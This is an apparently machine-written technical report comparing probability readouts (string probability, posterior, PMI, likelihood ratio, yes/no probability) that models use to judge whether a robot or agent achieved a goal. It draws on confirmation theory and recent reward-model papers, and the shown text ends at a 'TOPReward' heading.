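# Which probability should count as a model's judgement that a goal was achieved

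## The question and the quantities on offer

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. A vision-language model does the same but can also take images or video as input. Researchers and engineers now use both to judge whether a goal was achieved, such as whether a robot finished a chore or a software agent did the job its user gave it. One model can judge many goals, so nobody has to write a separate test for each. But a model's output contains several numbers that might count as its judgement, and people who pick different numbers can reach different verdicts on the same video. Philosophers of science have long argued over a closely related question, how to measure the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis, and much of what they worked out applies here.

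Suppose an engineer tells a robot arm to peel an apple, films the attempt, and uses a vision-language model to judge whether it succeeded. In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) prompt the model with the video, a statement that it shows a robot completing the task, and a request to decide whether the statement is true. They then take the log probability that the model gives to "True" as the next word. They also tried using the probability of the instruction's own words following the video, but found it less effective. They suspect that the word "apple" becomes probable whenever an apple appears in the video, whether or not it has been peeled. One could also measure how much the video raises the probability of "True" relative to a blanked-out video, or compare the probabilities of "True" and "False".

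The record, E, is the evidence the model receives about what happened, which may be text, video or an agent's log. The goal statement, g, is the sentence that describes the goal, and G is the proposition that the goal was achieved. A readout is any number someone takes from a model and treats as the model's judgement that G is true.

### From tokens to strings

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. To find the probability of a whole sentence, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each computed in the light of everything before it. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the standard formula. For a goal statement with n tokens, it reads:

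P(g | E) = P(g₁ | E) × P(g₂ | E, g₁) × … × P(gₙ | E, g₁, …, gₙ₋₁)

This product is the string probability. In an invented example, a model scoring "the robot peeled the apple" after the video might give "the" a probability of 0.30, "robot" 0.40, "peeled" 0.05, the second "the" 0.60 and "apple" 0.50. The product is 0.0018. Most of the factors depend on how people begin sentences and what they tend to mention, so 0.0018 is not the probability that the robot peeled the apple. Only "peeled" has much to do with success, and its probability is lower because "held", "lifted" and other verbs would fit the video too. A longer sentence would also score lower because it has more factors.

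### Strings and propositions

The problem is that a language model's probabilities are over strings rather than propositions. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) defines a language model as a distribution that weights strings by how probably they occur in a particular language. The definition does not depend on whether the strings are true. Probabilities over propositions have to respect logic, and *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) lists the requirements: the probabilities of a sentence and its negation must sum to one, logically equivalent sentences must have the same probability, and a sentence must be at least as probable as any sentence that entails it.

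String probabilities need not meet any of these requirements. "The robot peeled the apple" and "the apple was peeled by the robot" are true in the same circumstances, yet a model will usually give them different probabilities. The string probabilities of "the robot peeled the apple" and "the robot did not peel the apple" sum to far less than one, because every other sentence that might follow the video also gets some of the probability. The worst failure is on entailment. "The robot peeled the apple or it did not" must be true, but its string probability cannot exceed that of "the robot peeled the apple", because it begins with those words and each further word multiplies the probability by at most one.

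*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) explains what string probabilities contain. It assumes that a speaker starts with a message and puts it into words, either correctly or with an error. To get the probability of a string, one multiplies the probability of each possible message by the probability that it is expressed as that string, then adds up the results. "He went to the store" should therefore be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store", because people more often have something to say about an unnamed man than about someone called Cordelia. This effect can outweigh grammar. GPT-2, an early language model, gave "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". The same will happen with goals. A model may give a low probability to the statement of an unusual goal because people seldom mention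 such things, which has no bearing on whether the robot succeeded.

What people write also differs from what happens. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, cite earlier findings that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow. They also consider a coin biased towards heads. Two kinds of model would give "heads" a probability other than the coin's bias. A model that imitates text will reproduce writers' habits in talking about coins, and a model that aims to predict the next toss correctly should always output "heads", giving it a probability of one.

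Adding up the probabilities of all the strings that mean the same thing partly solves this problem. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, imagines a model assessing a patient, where "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" express the same state. One prompt gives the phrases probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, and a reworded prompt with the same information gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The total is 0.60 both times, so adding removes the effect of how probability is shared among wordings, which Holtzman and colleagues call surface-form competition. But 0.60 is still the probability that the model uses wording that means "urgent", not the probability that the patient's state is urgent. In Dixon's example, checking such totals against known cases might show that the appropriate probability of urgency is 0.51.

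Short answers have this problem too. Chen and colleagues paired videos of 150 successful robot episodes with their correct instructions and report an average log-probability of −1.68 for "True". If the logarithms are natural, this corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.19. With instructions from other tasks, the average fell to −5.04, or about 0.006. The score therefore separates correct from incorrect instructions well, but someone who read it as the probability of success would give a typical completed task only about a one-in-five chance of having succeeded.

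### Two meanings of "likelihood"

Papers in this area use "likelihood" in incompatible ways. In machine learning it often means a string probability, which is how probable the words are given the record. Some authors use it even more loosely, as Chen and colleagues do when they write of the model's likelihood that the task is complete. To a statistician, the likelihood of a hypothesis G is the probability of the evidence E if the hypothesis is true, P(E | G), not the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, P(G | E). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (Joyce, 2003) calls the statisticians' terminology unfortunate but by now unavoidable.

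His example shows how much the two conditional probabilities can differ. About 16.6 million Americans alive at the start of 2000 were aged 75 or over, and about 1.36 million of them died that year, out of 2.4 million deaths in all. For a randomly chosen American, the probability of dying that year given being 75 or over was 0.082, and the probability of being 75 or over given dying that year was 0.57. The rest of this report uses "likelihood" only in the statistician's sense.

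### The posterior and three measures of support

Now set strings aside for a moment and suppose that a model does supply genuine probabilities for propositions. The prior, P(G), is the probability of success before the record comes in. The posterior, P(G | E), is the probability afterwards. Bayes' theorem connects them:

P(G | E) = P(G) × P(E | G) / P(E)

The posterior is the probability that the robot peeled the apple, all things considered. Philosophers call this absolute confirmation, or firmness. They call how much the video contributed to that probability incremental confirmation. One can be high when the other is low. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* describes a drug test that correctly identifies 95% of heroin users and 90% of non-users, in a population where 3% use heroin. A positive result is strong evidence of heroin use, raising the probability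 that a randomly chosen person is a user from 0.03 to 0.227, but that person is still probably not a user.

The table lists the measures of the increment that are relevant here and the value each takes when the record makes no difference.

| Quantity | Formula | Value if the record is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| String probability | P(g \| E) | P(g) |
| Posterior | P(G \| E) | P(G) |
| Pointwise mutual information (PMI) | log [P(G \| E) / P(G)] | 0 |
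| Difference measure | P(G \| E) − P(G) | 0 |
| Likelihood ratio | P(E \| G) / P(E \| not-G) | 1 |

PMI is the machine-learning name for what philosophers call the log-ratio measure. Researchers can also compute it for strings by replacing G with g. They estimate the denominator with a baseline prompt, which is the same prompt with the record removed or blanked. By Bayes' theorem, PMI also equals log [P(E | G) / P(E)], so it measures both how much the video raises the probability of success and how much assuming success raises the probability of the video.

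The likelihood ratio looks harder to obtain, since it asks how probable an entire video would be if the robot had succeeded or failed. In fact nobody needs to compute that. Write Bayes' theorem once for G and once for not-G, divide one by the other, and P(E) cancels:

P(G | E) / P(not-G | E) = [P(G) / P(not-G)] × [P(E | G) / P(E | not-G)]

The fractions built from G and not-G are odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore the posterior odds divided by the prior odds. In the drug test, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.10, or 9.5.

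### One goal, one prior

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation describes one principle as a cornerstone of every probabilistic theory: for a fixed hypothesis, confirmation and posterior move together. It is easy to check that the measures above obey it. Write p for the prior and q for the posterior. Then:

PMI = log q − log p

Difference = q − p

Likelihood ratio = [q / (1 − q)] × [(1 − p) / p]

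When p is fixed somewhere between 0 and 1, each expression increases with q, so all of them rank records in the same order as the posterior. For example, if the robot attempts the same apple a hundred times from the same starting position, an engineer can sort the films from most to least convincing by any of the four numbers and get the same list.

With some scoring procedures, the choice among these quantities makes no difference at all. Chen and colleagues plot progress within an episode by rescaling the log-probabilities so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Subtracting a constant baseline first would turn each log-probability into a PMI but leave the plotted curve unchanged.

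### How PMI and the likelihood ratio are related

PMI looks only at success. The likelihood ratio looks at success and failure together, and a line of algebra shows how. Divide the top and the bottom of the likelihood ratio by P(E) and take logarithms:

log [P(E | G) / P(E | not-G)] = log [P(E | G) / P(E)] − log [P(E | not-G) / P(E)]

The terms on the right are the PMI for "achieved" and the PMI for "not achieved". The log likelihood ratio is the first minus the second. A record can therefore have a high likelihood ratio because it makes success much more probable than before, makes failure much less probable, or does some of each.

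To compute part of their success-detection score, Chen and colleagues take the log-probability of "True" minus the log-probability of "False" at several points in a video. They then average this margin over the last three points and subtract its average over the first three. This treats the margin from the opening as a prior and the margin from the whole video as a posterior.

PMI also has an upper limit. No posterior can exceed one, so P(G | E) / P(G) can never exceed 1 / P(G), and PMI can never exceed −log P(G). If a goal has a prior of 0.90, even the clearest video can multiply its probability by at most 1.11. With a prior of 0.01, the limit is 100. The likelihood ratio has no upper limit, because it grows with the posterior odds, which increase without bound as the posterior approaches one.

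An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the effect of the ceiling. Pupils take a mathematics exam after studying algebra, geometry, both or neither. Learning that a pupil passed raises the probability that the pupil took algebra from 0.70 to 0.996, and the probability that the pupil took geometry from 0.13 to 0.24. The ratio measure is higher for geometry (1.88) than for algebra (1.42), although algebra's ratio is almost at its limit of 1.43. The likelihood ratio is much higher for algebra (106) than for geometry (2.16).

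### Three goals side by side

Suppose a household robot has three goals. Goal A is to switch on a lamp, which it nearly always does. Goal B is to peel an apple in one unbroken strip, which it almost never does. Goal C is to put a cup on a shelf, which it does half the time. Given a video of each attempt, a model assigns the posteriors below. The numbers are invented and the logarithms are natural.

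| Goal | Prior | Posterior | Posterior / prior | PMI, achieved | PMI, not achieved | Difference | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.1 | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0.09 | 11 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.20 | 20 | 3.00 | −0.21 | 0.19 | 24.75 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 0.68 | −3.91 | 0.49 | 99 |

PMI ranks B first by a wide margin, although B probably failed, with a posterior probability of 0.80 that the strip broke. The film of the apple made success twenty times as probable as before, but the "not achieved" column shows that it lowered the probability of failure only from 0.99 to 0.80. The film of the cup reduced the probability of failure to almost zero. The likelihood ratio takes the change in the probability of failure into account and PMI does not, so the likelihood ratio ranks C well ahead.

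Like PMI, the difference measure and the likelihood ratio rank B above A, even though A almost certainly succeeded. Any measure of this kind can do the same, because the record can add little to the probability of a goal that was nearly certain beforehand. Only the posterior column puts A and C level at the top and B at the bottom, so it is the right column for judging which jobs the robot finished.

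The same pattern appears in another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's cases, in which a patient has symptoms that fit both Lyme disease, which is rare in the area, and influenza, which is common. When the patient turns out to have a fever, the probability of Lyme disease rises from 0.03 to about 0.13, and that of influenza from 0.27 to about 0.89. The increase is larger for Lyme disease on the ratio measure (4.19 against 3.27) but larger for influenza on the difference measure (0.61 against 0.09).

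### When the choice makes a difference

An engineer ranking repeated attempts at one job can ignore most of this. The choice of number matters when comparing different goals, as in the table, or the same goal in different contexts. Suppose one apple starts half-peeled, with a prior of 0.60, and another starts whole, with a prior of 0.05. If the films raise these to 0.90 and 0.60, the posterior is higher for the first attempt, but every incremental measure is higher for the second.

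It also matters when someone sets a threshold. A rule that counts a goal as achieved once its probability has at least doubled would accept B and reject both A and C. No film could make A pass, and C would pass only if its probability reached 1. A fixed threshold on PMI amounts to a different threshold on the posterior for each goal, and that threshold is very lenient when the prior is low.

Adding scores together also requires their sizes to be meaningful, not just their order. The posteriors in the table sum to 2.18, which is the expected number of jobs done. The differences sum to 0.77, which is how much the films raised that expected number. The PMI scores sum to about 3.8, but this total can't be interpreted as an expected number of successes or a change in one, and nearly four-fifths of it comes from the job that probably failed.

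*Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity* (2014) considers which measures could support such uses of size. It argues that because any estimate of a prior is a little uncertain, a measure should respond to small errors in the same way wherever they occur. Moving the prior of B from 0.01 to 0.02 is the same change as moving the prior of its failure from 0.99 to 0.98, but it shifts the PMI for success by 0.69 and the PMI for failure by only 0.01. The log likelihood ratio shifts by 0.70 in size under either description. The paper concludes that only the log likelihood ratio could be a scale on which differences in size mean the same thing throughout, but leaves open whether any measure qualifies. The argument depends on how the paper defines a small error, since the size of error that counts as small shrinks as a probability nears 0 or 1.

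All of these comparisons assumed genuine probabilities of propositions, and further problems arise when the probabilities are of strings. A real prior must equal the average of the posteriors that the possible records would produce, weighted by how probable each record is. The output of a baseline prompt need not meet this condition, since a model may respond to a blank video in a way peculiar to that input. The readouts can also disagree about how to rank films. Suppose that after one film a model gives "True" a probability of 0.30 and "False" 0.10, with the rest spread over other words, and that after a second film it gives them 0.40 and 0.50. The second film has the higher probability of "True", but the first has the better odds of "True" against "False", three to one compared with four to five. This could not happen with a proposition and its negation, because their probabilities would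 sum to one. With strings, an engineer has to choose between these readouts even when sorting films of a single apple.

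## First view: score the wording of the goal

The most direct readout is the string probability, P(g | E). It is a poor estimate of the probability of success, but it may still separate good attempts from bad ones, and researchers have used it successfully to train language models to reason.

### The case for scoring the wording

In most of this work the goal is to answer a question whose correct answer is already known. The model writes some reasoning and then an answer, and the researchers have to decide how much to reward it. Usually they use a checking program, which can make mistakes. For example, a program that compares strings may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the correct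 answer. Language models acting as judges more often make the opposite mistake of accepting wrong answers, and some have approved a response that consisted only of a colon.

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, use no checker. They replace the model's answer with the correct answer from the training data (the reference answer) and have the same model compute the probability of each token in the reference answer. They argue that this probability is the model's own evaluation of how well the reasoning leads to the correct answer. Here the question and the reasoning serve as the record, and the reference answer takes the place of the goal statement.

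They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on about 77,000 non-mathematical prompts. Its average score on seven reasoning benchmarks rose from 40.9 to 53.6. General Reasoner, which relies on a specially trained judge model, scored 52.0. Their reward subtracted the score that the answer gets without reasoning, so some of the improvement may come from measuring a rise in probability.

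The method needs no judge prompt, whose wording could affect the result, and nobody has to label individual attempts as right or wrong. It also gives a graded signal. A right-or-wrong checker gives every failed attempt the same score, so training cannot favour a nearly correct attempt over a nonsensical one. *GeneralThinker* (2026) introduces the log-probability of the correct answer as a reward for this reason.

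Another argument comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of making a language model, in which developers adjust the model to give the highest possible log-probability to each next token in a huge collection of text. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* that the log-probability of a reference answer is the same kind of quantity. (The "likelihood" in their title is the string probability.) A judge prompt, by contrast, depends on the model having learnt to follow instructions.

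### Adding up or averaging

Logarithms turn the product of token probabilities into a sum:

log P(g | E) = log P(g₁ | E) + log P(g₂ | E, g₁) + … + log P(gₙ | E, g₁, …, gₙ₋₁)

This is the summed log-probability. Dividing it by n, the number of tokens, gives the length-averaged log-probability. For "the robot peeled the apple", the invented token probabilities used earlier (0.30, 0.40, 0.05, 0.60 and 0.50) give a sum of −6.32 and an average of −1.26, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.28.

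When an engineer scores many films against one goal statement, n is constant, so the sum and the average rank the films identically. When the statements differ, the two scores can rank them differently. Suppose the sentence continues "with a knife", and the three extra words have probabilities of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.60. The sum falls to −9.64, while the average rises to −1.21. Averaging removes the penalty for length, but it also rewards adding predictable words, here "a" and "knife". The longer sentence therefore gets the better average, even though it makes a stronger claim and so cannot be more probable as a proposition.

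Yu and colleagues take the ordinary mean of the token probabilities instead of their product. They compare an answer whose tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 with one where the first probability is 0.05 and the other two are unchanged. The second product is five times as large as the first, although the difference may only reflect a choice between synonyms. The means are 0.54 and 0.55.

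The mean's steadiness is a drawback when the meaning depends on one word. If a film clearly shows that the robot never peeled the apple, the probability of "peeled" might drop from 0.05 to 0.0001. The mean for the sentence would fall only from 0.37 to 0.36, while the summed log-probability would fall from −6.32 to −12.53. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method that might help. The method, Direct Reasoning Optimization, gives more weight to the tokens whose probabilities vary most from one attempt to another. In the apple sentence, those would probably include "peeled" but not "the".

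### Comparing the versions

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared these choices by training two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, with each score as the reward. They used four datasets. MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000) have short answers that a program can check. NuminaProof (about 50,000 mathematical proofs) and Alpaca (about 50,000 general instructions with responses) have mostly long answers and no checker.

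For each question, the model wrote several pieces of reasoning, and training made the ones with above-average rewards more probable. The rewards included the probability of the reference answer, its log-probability (either summed or averaged over its length), and the mean of its token probabilities. For comparison, the researchers also rewarded exact matches with the reference answer, and separately trained the models to produce it without reasoning.

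The first four rows below give the percentage of correct answers when the model always picks the most probable token. The last four give perplexity, which is e raised to minus the average log-probability per token; lower is better. A perplexity of 3 means the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among three equally probable tokens.

| Model and dataset | Before training | Exact match | Log-probability (summed) | Probability | Mean token probability | No reasoning |
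|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 17.1% | 42.7% | 43.3% | 44.2% | 44.0% | 14.4% |
| Qwen, MATH | 21.2% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 56.5% | 57.4% | 18.3% |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 10.1% | 28.6% | 32.4% | 31.8% | 30.8% | 9.9% |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 14.0% | 38.3% | 37.9% | 38.7% | 39.2% | 11.5% |
| Llama, NuminaProof | 3.62 | – | 3.04 | 3.62 | 3.05 | 3.04 |
| Qwen, NuminaProof | 3.27 | – | 2.77 | 3.27 | 2.78 | 2.77 |
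| Llama, Alpaca | 3.85 | – | 2.56 | 4.84 | 2.59 | 2.56 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 4.04 | – | 2.44 | 3.66 | 2.46 | 2.44 |

The choice of reward made little difference on short answers. This is expected, because the probability of the reference answer is the chance that the model would give exactly that answer after its reasoning. Rewarding that probability amounts to rewarding exact matches, averaged over all the answers the model might have given.

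When the reward was plain probability, the models learned nothing on the proofs, because the probability of a whole proof is so close to zero. At a perplexity of 3.62, a 200-token proof has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹². Lowering the perplexity to 3.04 would raise this to about 10⁻⁹⁷, a factor of more than a thousand trillion, but both rewards and the difference between them would still be effectively zero. The log-probability would rise from about −257 to −222, a difference large enough to use in training.

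The logarithm also penalizes confident mistakes. Raising the probability of the correct answer from 0.0001 to 0.01 barely increases the reward if the reward is the probability, but increases it a lot if the reward is the log-probability. After training on MATH, Llama had a perplexity of 2.2 on the reference answers with the log-probability reward, 7.1 with the probability reward and 13.9 with exact matching. But a model trained with the log-probability reward keeps some probability on every plausible answer, which is a drawback when it draws its tokens at random according to their probabilities. Sampling this way, Llama answered 34.7% of MATH questions correctly after log-probability training and 41.4% after exact-match training.

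Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that log-probability is the only reward that performs well in every setting. On the datasets with long answers, though, mean token probability did about as well, coming within 0.03 of it in perplexity each time. Log-probability also did no better than training without reasoning on those datasets. Training with it came to resemble training without reasoning, as Llama's reasoning on the proofs shrank from an average of 474 tokens to 9. Before any training, the reference proof was already more probable directly after the question than after the model's own reasoning. Penalties that kept the reasoning long also lowered the log-probability of the proof. Kwiatkowski and colleagues have no complete explanation, but they suggest that the reasoning may matter because it puts distance between the question and the answer. If so, the score depended partly on the layout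 of the record.

### Closeness to a known answer

In all of these experiments, somebody already knew the right answer, and the score measures how strongly a piece of reasoning points towards it. Someone judging a goal, however, is given the goal statement and has to find out whether it is true.

Many goals also have more than one good outcome. If the goal is to prove a theorem, a model may find a valid proof that looks nothing like the reference proof, and the reasoning that leads to it may make the reference proof less probable. Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, reduce this problem by measuring how probable the reference answer is given the answer the model produced. An answer that matches the reference in meaning but not in wording can then get partial or nearly full credit. But the score still measures agreement with the reference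 answer, and a different answer may also satisfy the goal.

Scoring the goal statement itself requires no reference answer. It would work only if true statements about a record were reliably more probable than false ones, or if there were some other way to recover truth from the probabilities of strings.

### A theorem about truth in text

Suppose the record is a text, x, and the goal statement is a sentence, y. If x entails y, meaning that y is true in every situation where x is true, the record guarantees that the goal was achieved. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) sets out a theorem, which Merrill had helped to prove two years earlier, on how to detect entailment from string probabilities alone.

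The theorem assumes an ideal language model, one whose probabilities match exactly how often people produce each text. It also assumes that people follow a simplified version of the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers try to be truthful and informative without saying more than they need to. A speaker with beliefs w, having said x, says y next with a probability proportional to

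exp[i(y | x, w) − c(y)]

Here i(y | x, w) is the information that y gives to a listener who has already heard x. It is zero if y adds nothing and negative if y is false. The cost, c(y), is higher for long or complicated sentences.

Write P(xy) for the probability that a text begins with x followed by y, whatever comes afterwards, and P(x, end) for the probability that it consists of x and then stops. The test for entailment is

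score(x, y) = log [P(xy) / P(x, end)] − log [P(yy) / P(y, end)]

and the theorem says that a score of zero indicates that x entails y.

The proof compares saying y after x with stopping, which gives the listener no information. If x entails y, then saying y gives no information either, whatever the speaker's beliefs. The two options therefore differ only in cost, and the first ratio equals exp[c(end) − c(y)]. Repeating y straight after y is equally uninformative, so the second ratio has the same value and the score is zero. The second ratio measures the cost of saying y so that long sentences are not penalised for their length.

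If x does not entail y, then y is informative on some beliefs and false on others, and the score will usually differ from zero. A later correction to the proof added an exception for cases where y nearly contradicts x, meaning the two are very unlikely to be true together. The gains and losses can then cancel out, giving a score of zero. Such pairs may be rare, but they are a problem for judging goals because a zero score could mean either certain success or almost certain failure.

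An invented example shows how much this test differs from reading off P(g | E). Let y be "the robot peeled the apple". In the first record, the robot removed all the apple's skin. After this record, the model gives y a probability of 0.002 and stopping 0.10, a ratio of 0.02. After y itself, it gives a repetition of y 0.001 and stopping 0.05, which is also a ratio of 0.02, so the score is zero and the test correctly detects entailment. In the second record, the robot only picked up the apple. Here y adds information, and the model gives it 0.03 and stopping 0.10, a ratio of 0.3. If the ratio after y is again 0.02, the score is log 15, or about 2.7, so the test finds no entailment. The raw probability of y is fifteen times higher after the second record, even though that record doesn't establish whether the robot peeled anything.

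### The test on real models

Merrill and colleagues then tried the test on the smallest and largest public versions of six families of language models, from GPT-2 with 117 million parameters to Llama-2 with 70 billion. They used four established collections of sentence pairs labelled for entailment, and simple pairs they generated from templates.

On the four collections, the score distinguished entailed from non-entailed pairs imperfectly but better than chance, and models that were better at predicting text generally did better. But contrary to the theorem, entailed sentences tended to score higher than non-entailed ones, because they were more probable continuations than the theorem predicts. Contradictions, which should be improbable on any theory, do not explain this, since the pattern was much the same when the researchers left them out. Some template pairs did follow the theorem's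 direction. For example, "I saw James" entails "I saw James or Olivia", but hardly anyone would write the second sentence after the first.

To find out why, the researchers looked for sentences in ordinary text that follow from the five sentences before them. These made up 0.24% of their Wikipedia sample and 1.88% of a sample of news articles. Even on conservative assumptions, Grice's ideal speakers would produce them at most about once in 22,000 sentences. About 44% of the examples were repetitions, and 36% were summaries or conclusions, such as a restaurant reviewer writing that the oysters were disappointing after listing their faults.

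The researchers derived a version of the test that allows for writers repeating themselves in case a reader misses something. It too worked only in reverse, so such repetition doesn't seem to explain the reversal. They think conclusions are a better explanation, because the reasons that come first make a conclusion easier to take in, so it takes less effort to state. This account is preliminary, and it doesn't fully predict which kinds of sentence will follow the original direction. The models' probability estimates may also be wrong. For instance, language models tend to copy earlier text, which would inflate P(yy).

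### True statements that nobody writes

String probabilities evidently carry some information about truth, but whether a higher probability suggests that a sentence is true or false depends on what people choose to write. Merrill and colleagues give the example of someone who says "I have two cats." Both "I don't have a cat" and "I have a cat" are unlikely to come next, the first because it is false and the second because it is obvious. "One is orange" is a natural continuation, although the first sentence doesn't settle whether it is true.

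The same can happen with goals. If a robot's task was to put a cup on a shelf and the record shows that it put three cups there, "there is a cup on the shelf" is certainly true but a very odd thing to add. In an agent's log, though, the goal statement may be a probable last line after a successful run, because people often end an account of their work by stating the result. Perhaps it is also probable after an unsuccessful run that reads like a successful one.

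Averaging over length does not fix this, and neither does subtracting the score the statement gets without the record, because the record is what makes the statement obvious. Asking a question changes the situation, because once someone has asked whether there is a cup on the shelf, the obvious answer is worth giving.

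## Second view: ask whether the goal was achieved and read the probability of "yes"

An engineer can also phrase the goal as a question, such as "Did the robot peel the apple?", and read the probability that the model answers "yes". People who use this number generally treat it as an estimate of the posterior, P(G | E).

### The case for the posterior

Judging that something happened means believing it, and belief comes in degrees. Someone who watches a blurry film may be fairly sure, but not certain, that the robot peeled the apple. The posterior measures how strong that belief is.

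Decision theory, the study of rational choice, gives a practical reason to want this number. Its standard rule is to weigh each possible outcome of an action by its probability. Suppose that accepting an unfinished job costs an engineer nine minutes of repairs later, while rechecking a finished job wastes one minute. If p is the posterior, accepting costs 9 × (1 − p) minutes on average and rechecking wastes p minutes, so accepting is cheaper when p is above 0.9. In general, if a wrong acceptance costs a and a needless recheck costs b, the engineer should accept when

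p > a / (a + b)

None of the incremental measures can replace p here. In the earlier household robot example, peeling the apple in one strip had the highest PMI of the three goals but a posterior of only 0.20. Accepting that job would lose 7.2 minutes on average, compared with 0.2 for rechecking it. An engineer with only the likelihood ratio would also need the prior odds to decide.

### From a question to a number

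The engineer writes a prompt that contains the record, the goal and a question with two permitted answers. The model processes the prompt once and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Several of these tokens usually mean "yes", because "Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a space in front are separate entries in most vocabularies. The engineer adds up the variants of each answer and then renormalises, which means dividing by the total for both answers:

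readout = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

In an invented example, a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.28, "yes" 0.08, "No" 0.10 and "no" 0.02. The other 0.52 goes to words that might begin a longer reply, such as "The" or "Based". The totals are 0.36 for yes and 0.12 for no, and dividing 0.36 by their sum, 0.48, gives a readout of 0.75. Someone who skipped the division would get 0.36 and might conclude that the robot had probably failed, although "yes" is three times as probable as "no".

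Josef Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, describes a current system of this kind for judging robot videos. Its two answers are "true" and "false", and it works with their logits, the raw scores z that a model converts into probabilities:

p = exp[(z_true + b_true) / T] / {exp[(z_true + b_true) / T] + exp[(z_false + b_false) / T]}

The constants b correct a general bias towards one answer, and the temperature T makes all the probabilities more or less extreme. Episodes with known outcomes determine the values of b and T. In the released system, the b terms are almost zero and T is 0.9, which would turn a readout of 0.75 into 0.77.

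Other versions leave out some of these steps, and some allow more than two possible answers. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) mentions a method that asks for a score and takes the expected value over the possible score tokens.

### One answer for every goal

With a yes/no question, the model still reads the goal statement, but the score no longer includes the probabilities of the statement's tokens. The scored word is "yes" whether the goal was to switch on a lamp or to peel an apple in one strip, so a long or unusual goal no longer automatically lowers the score.

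Asking for a yes or no also removes surface-form competition among the answers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) consider it crucial to show the model the possible answers before it chooses, because the probability would otherwise be split between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

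A model may still assign too high a probability to "yes". If this bias adds the same amount to the log odds of "yes" for every goal, it does not change the ranking of goals, and a single correction removes it. The wording of the question can also affect the probability. The RoboJev paper describes sensitivity to rephrased instructions as a known weakness of vision-language reward models but did not test its own system for it.

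There is also a reason to expect the probability of "yes" to be related to whether the goal was achieved. Suppose a model learns from many texts in which people look at a record, ask whether a goal was achieved and answer correctly. Among records that look alike to the model, the share followed by "yes" equals the share of successes, and a model that predicts text well will give "yes" that probability. The argument requires people to answer accurately and to ask about successes and failures in proportion to how often each occurs. It also applies less well after a developer has trained the model to give correct answers, because the model then does best by putting all its probability on the more likely answer, as with the biased coin that Wagner and Abend discuss.

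### P(True) and VQAScore

Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied whether language models can judge whether their own answers are correct. They showed a model a question and a proposed answer, offered the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and read the probability of the first option, which they called P(True).

Kadavath and colleagues began with multiple-choice questions, pairing each with its correct answer and with a randomly chosen wrong one. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on these pairs except near the extremes, where it was overconfident. They then asked the models about answers the models had produced themselves. This was harder, perhaps because a model rates its own mistakes as plausible. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, its calibration was reasonable,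 and answers that scored above 0.5 were correct much more often than answers overall. Showing the model several of its other attempts at the same question also helped on questions with short answers.

Something similar is probably true of goals. Failure is easy to recognise in a video of a robot doing an unrelated task, but harder once a policy has learnt to imitate successful attempts, because its failures will look like successes.

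With P(True), the model checks an answer against what it learnt in training. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to an external record, an image, in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*. To calculate their VQAScore, they ask a model "Does this figure show", followed by a description and a request to answer yes or no, and take the probability of "Yes". They wanted to replace CLIPScore, a popular measure that converts the image and the description into lists of numbers and calculates how similar they are. CLIPScore handles word order badly and can confuse "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse".

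Each item in Winoground, one of their tests, has two images and two captions that use the same words in different orders. A method gets credit only if it picks the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. Guessing would score 16.7%, and people score 85.5%. CLIPScore scored 7.8%. A method can fall below chance if it tends to rate one of the two images higher whichever caption it is given. VQAScore reached 29.8% with LLaVA-1.5, an existing model, and 46.0% with a model that Lin and colleagues trained for the purpose, so the improvement came partly from the model and partly from the question.

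Lin and colleagues describe VQAScore as an extension of VisualGPTScore, which uses the probability of the caption given the image, the string probability of the first view. VQAScore moves the caption into the question, so a caption no longer scores well just because it is a familiar phrase. But they didn't set out to judge whether goals were achieved, and for videos they average the score over frames. This average suits a question like "Does this show a dog?" but not a goal that the robot reaches only in the last few seconds, since most frames of a perfect attempt would show an unpeeled apple.

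### TOPReward

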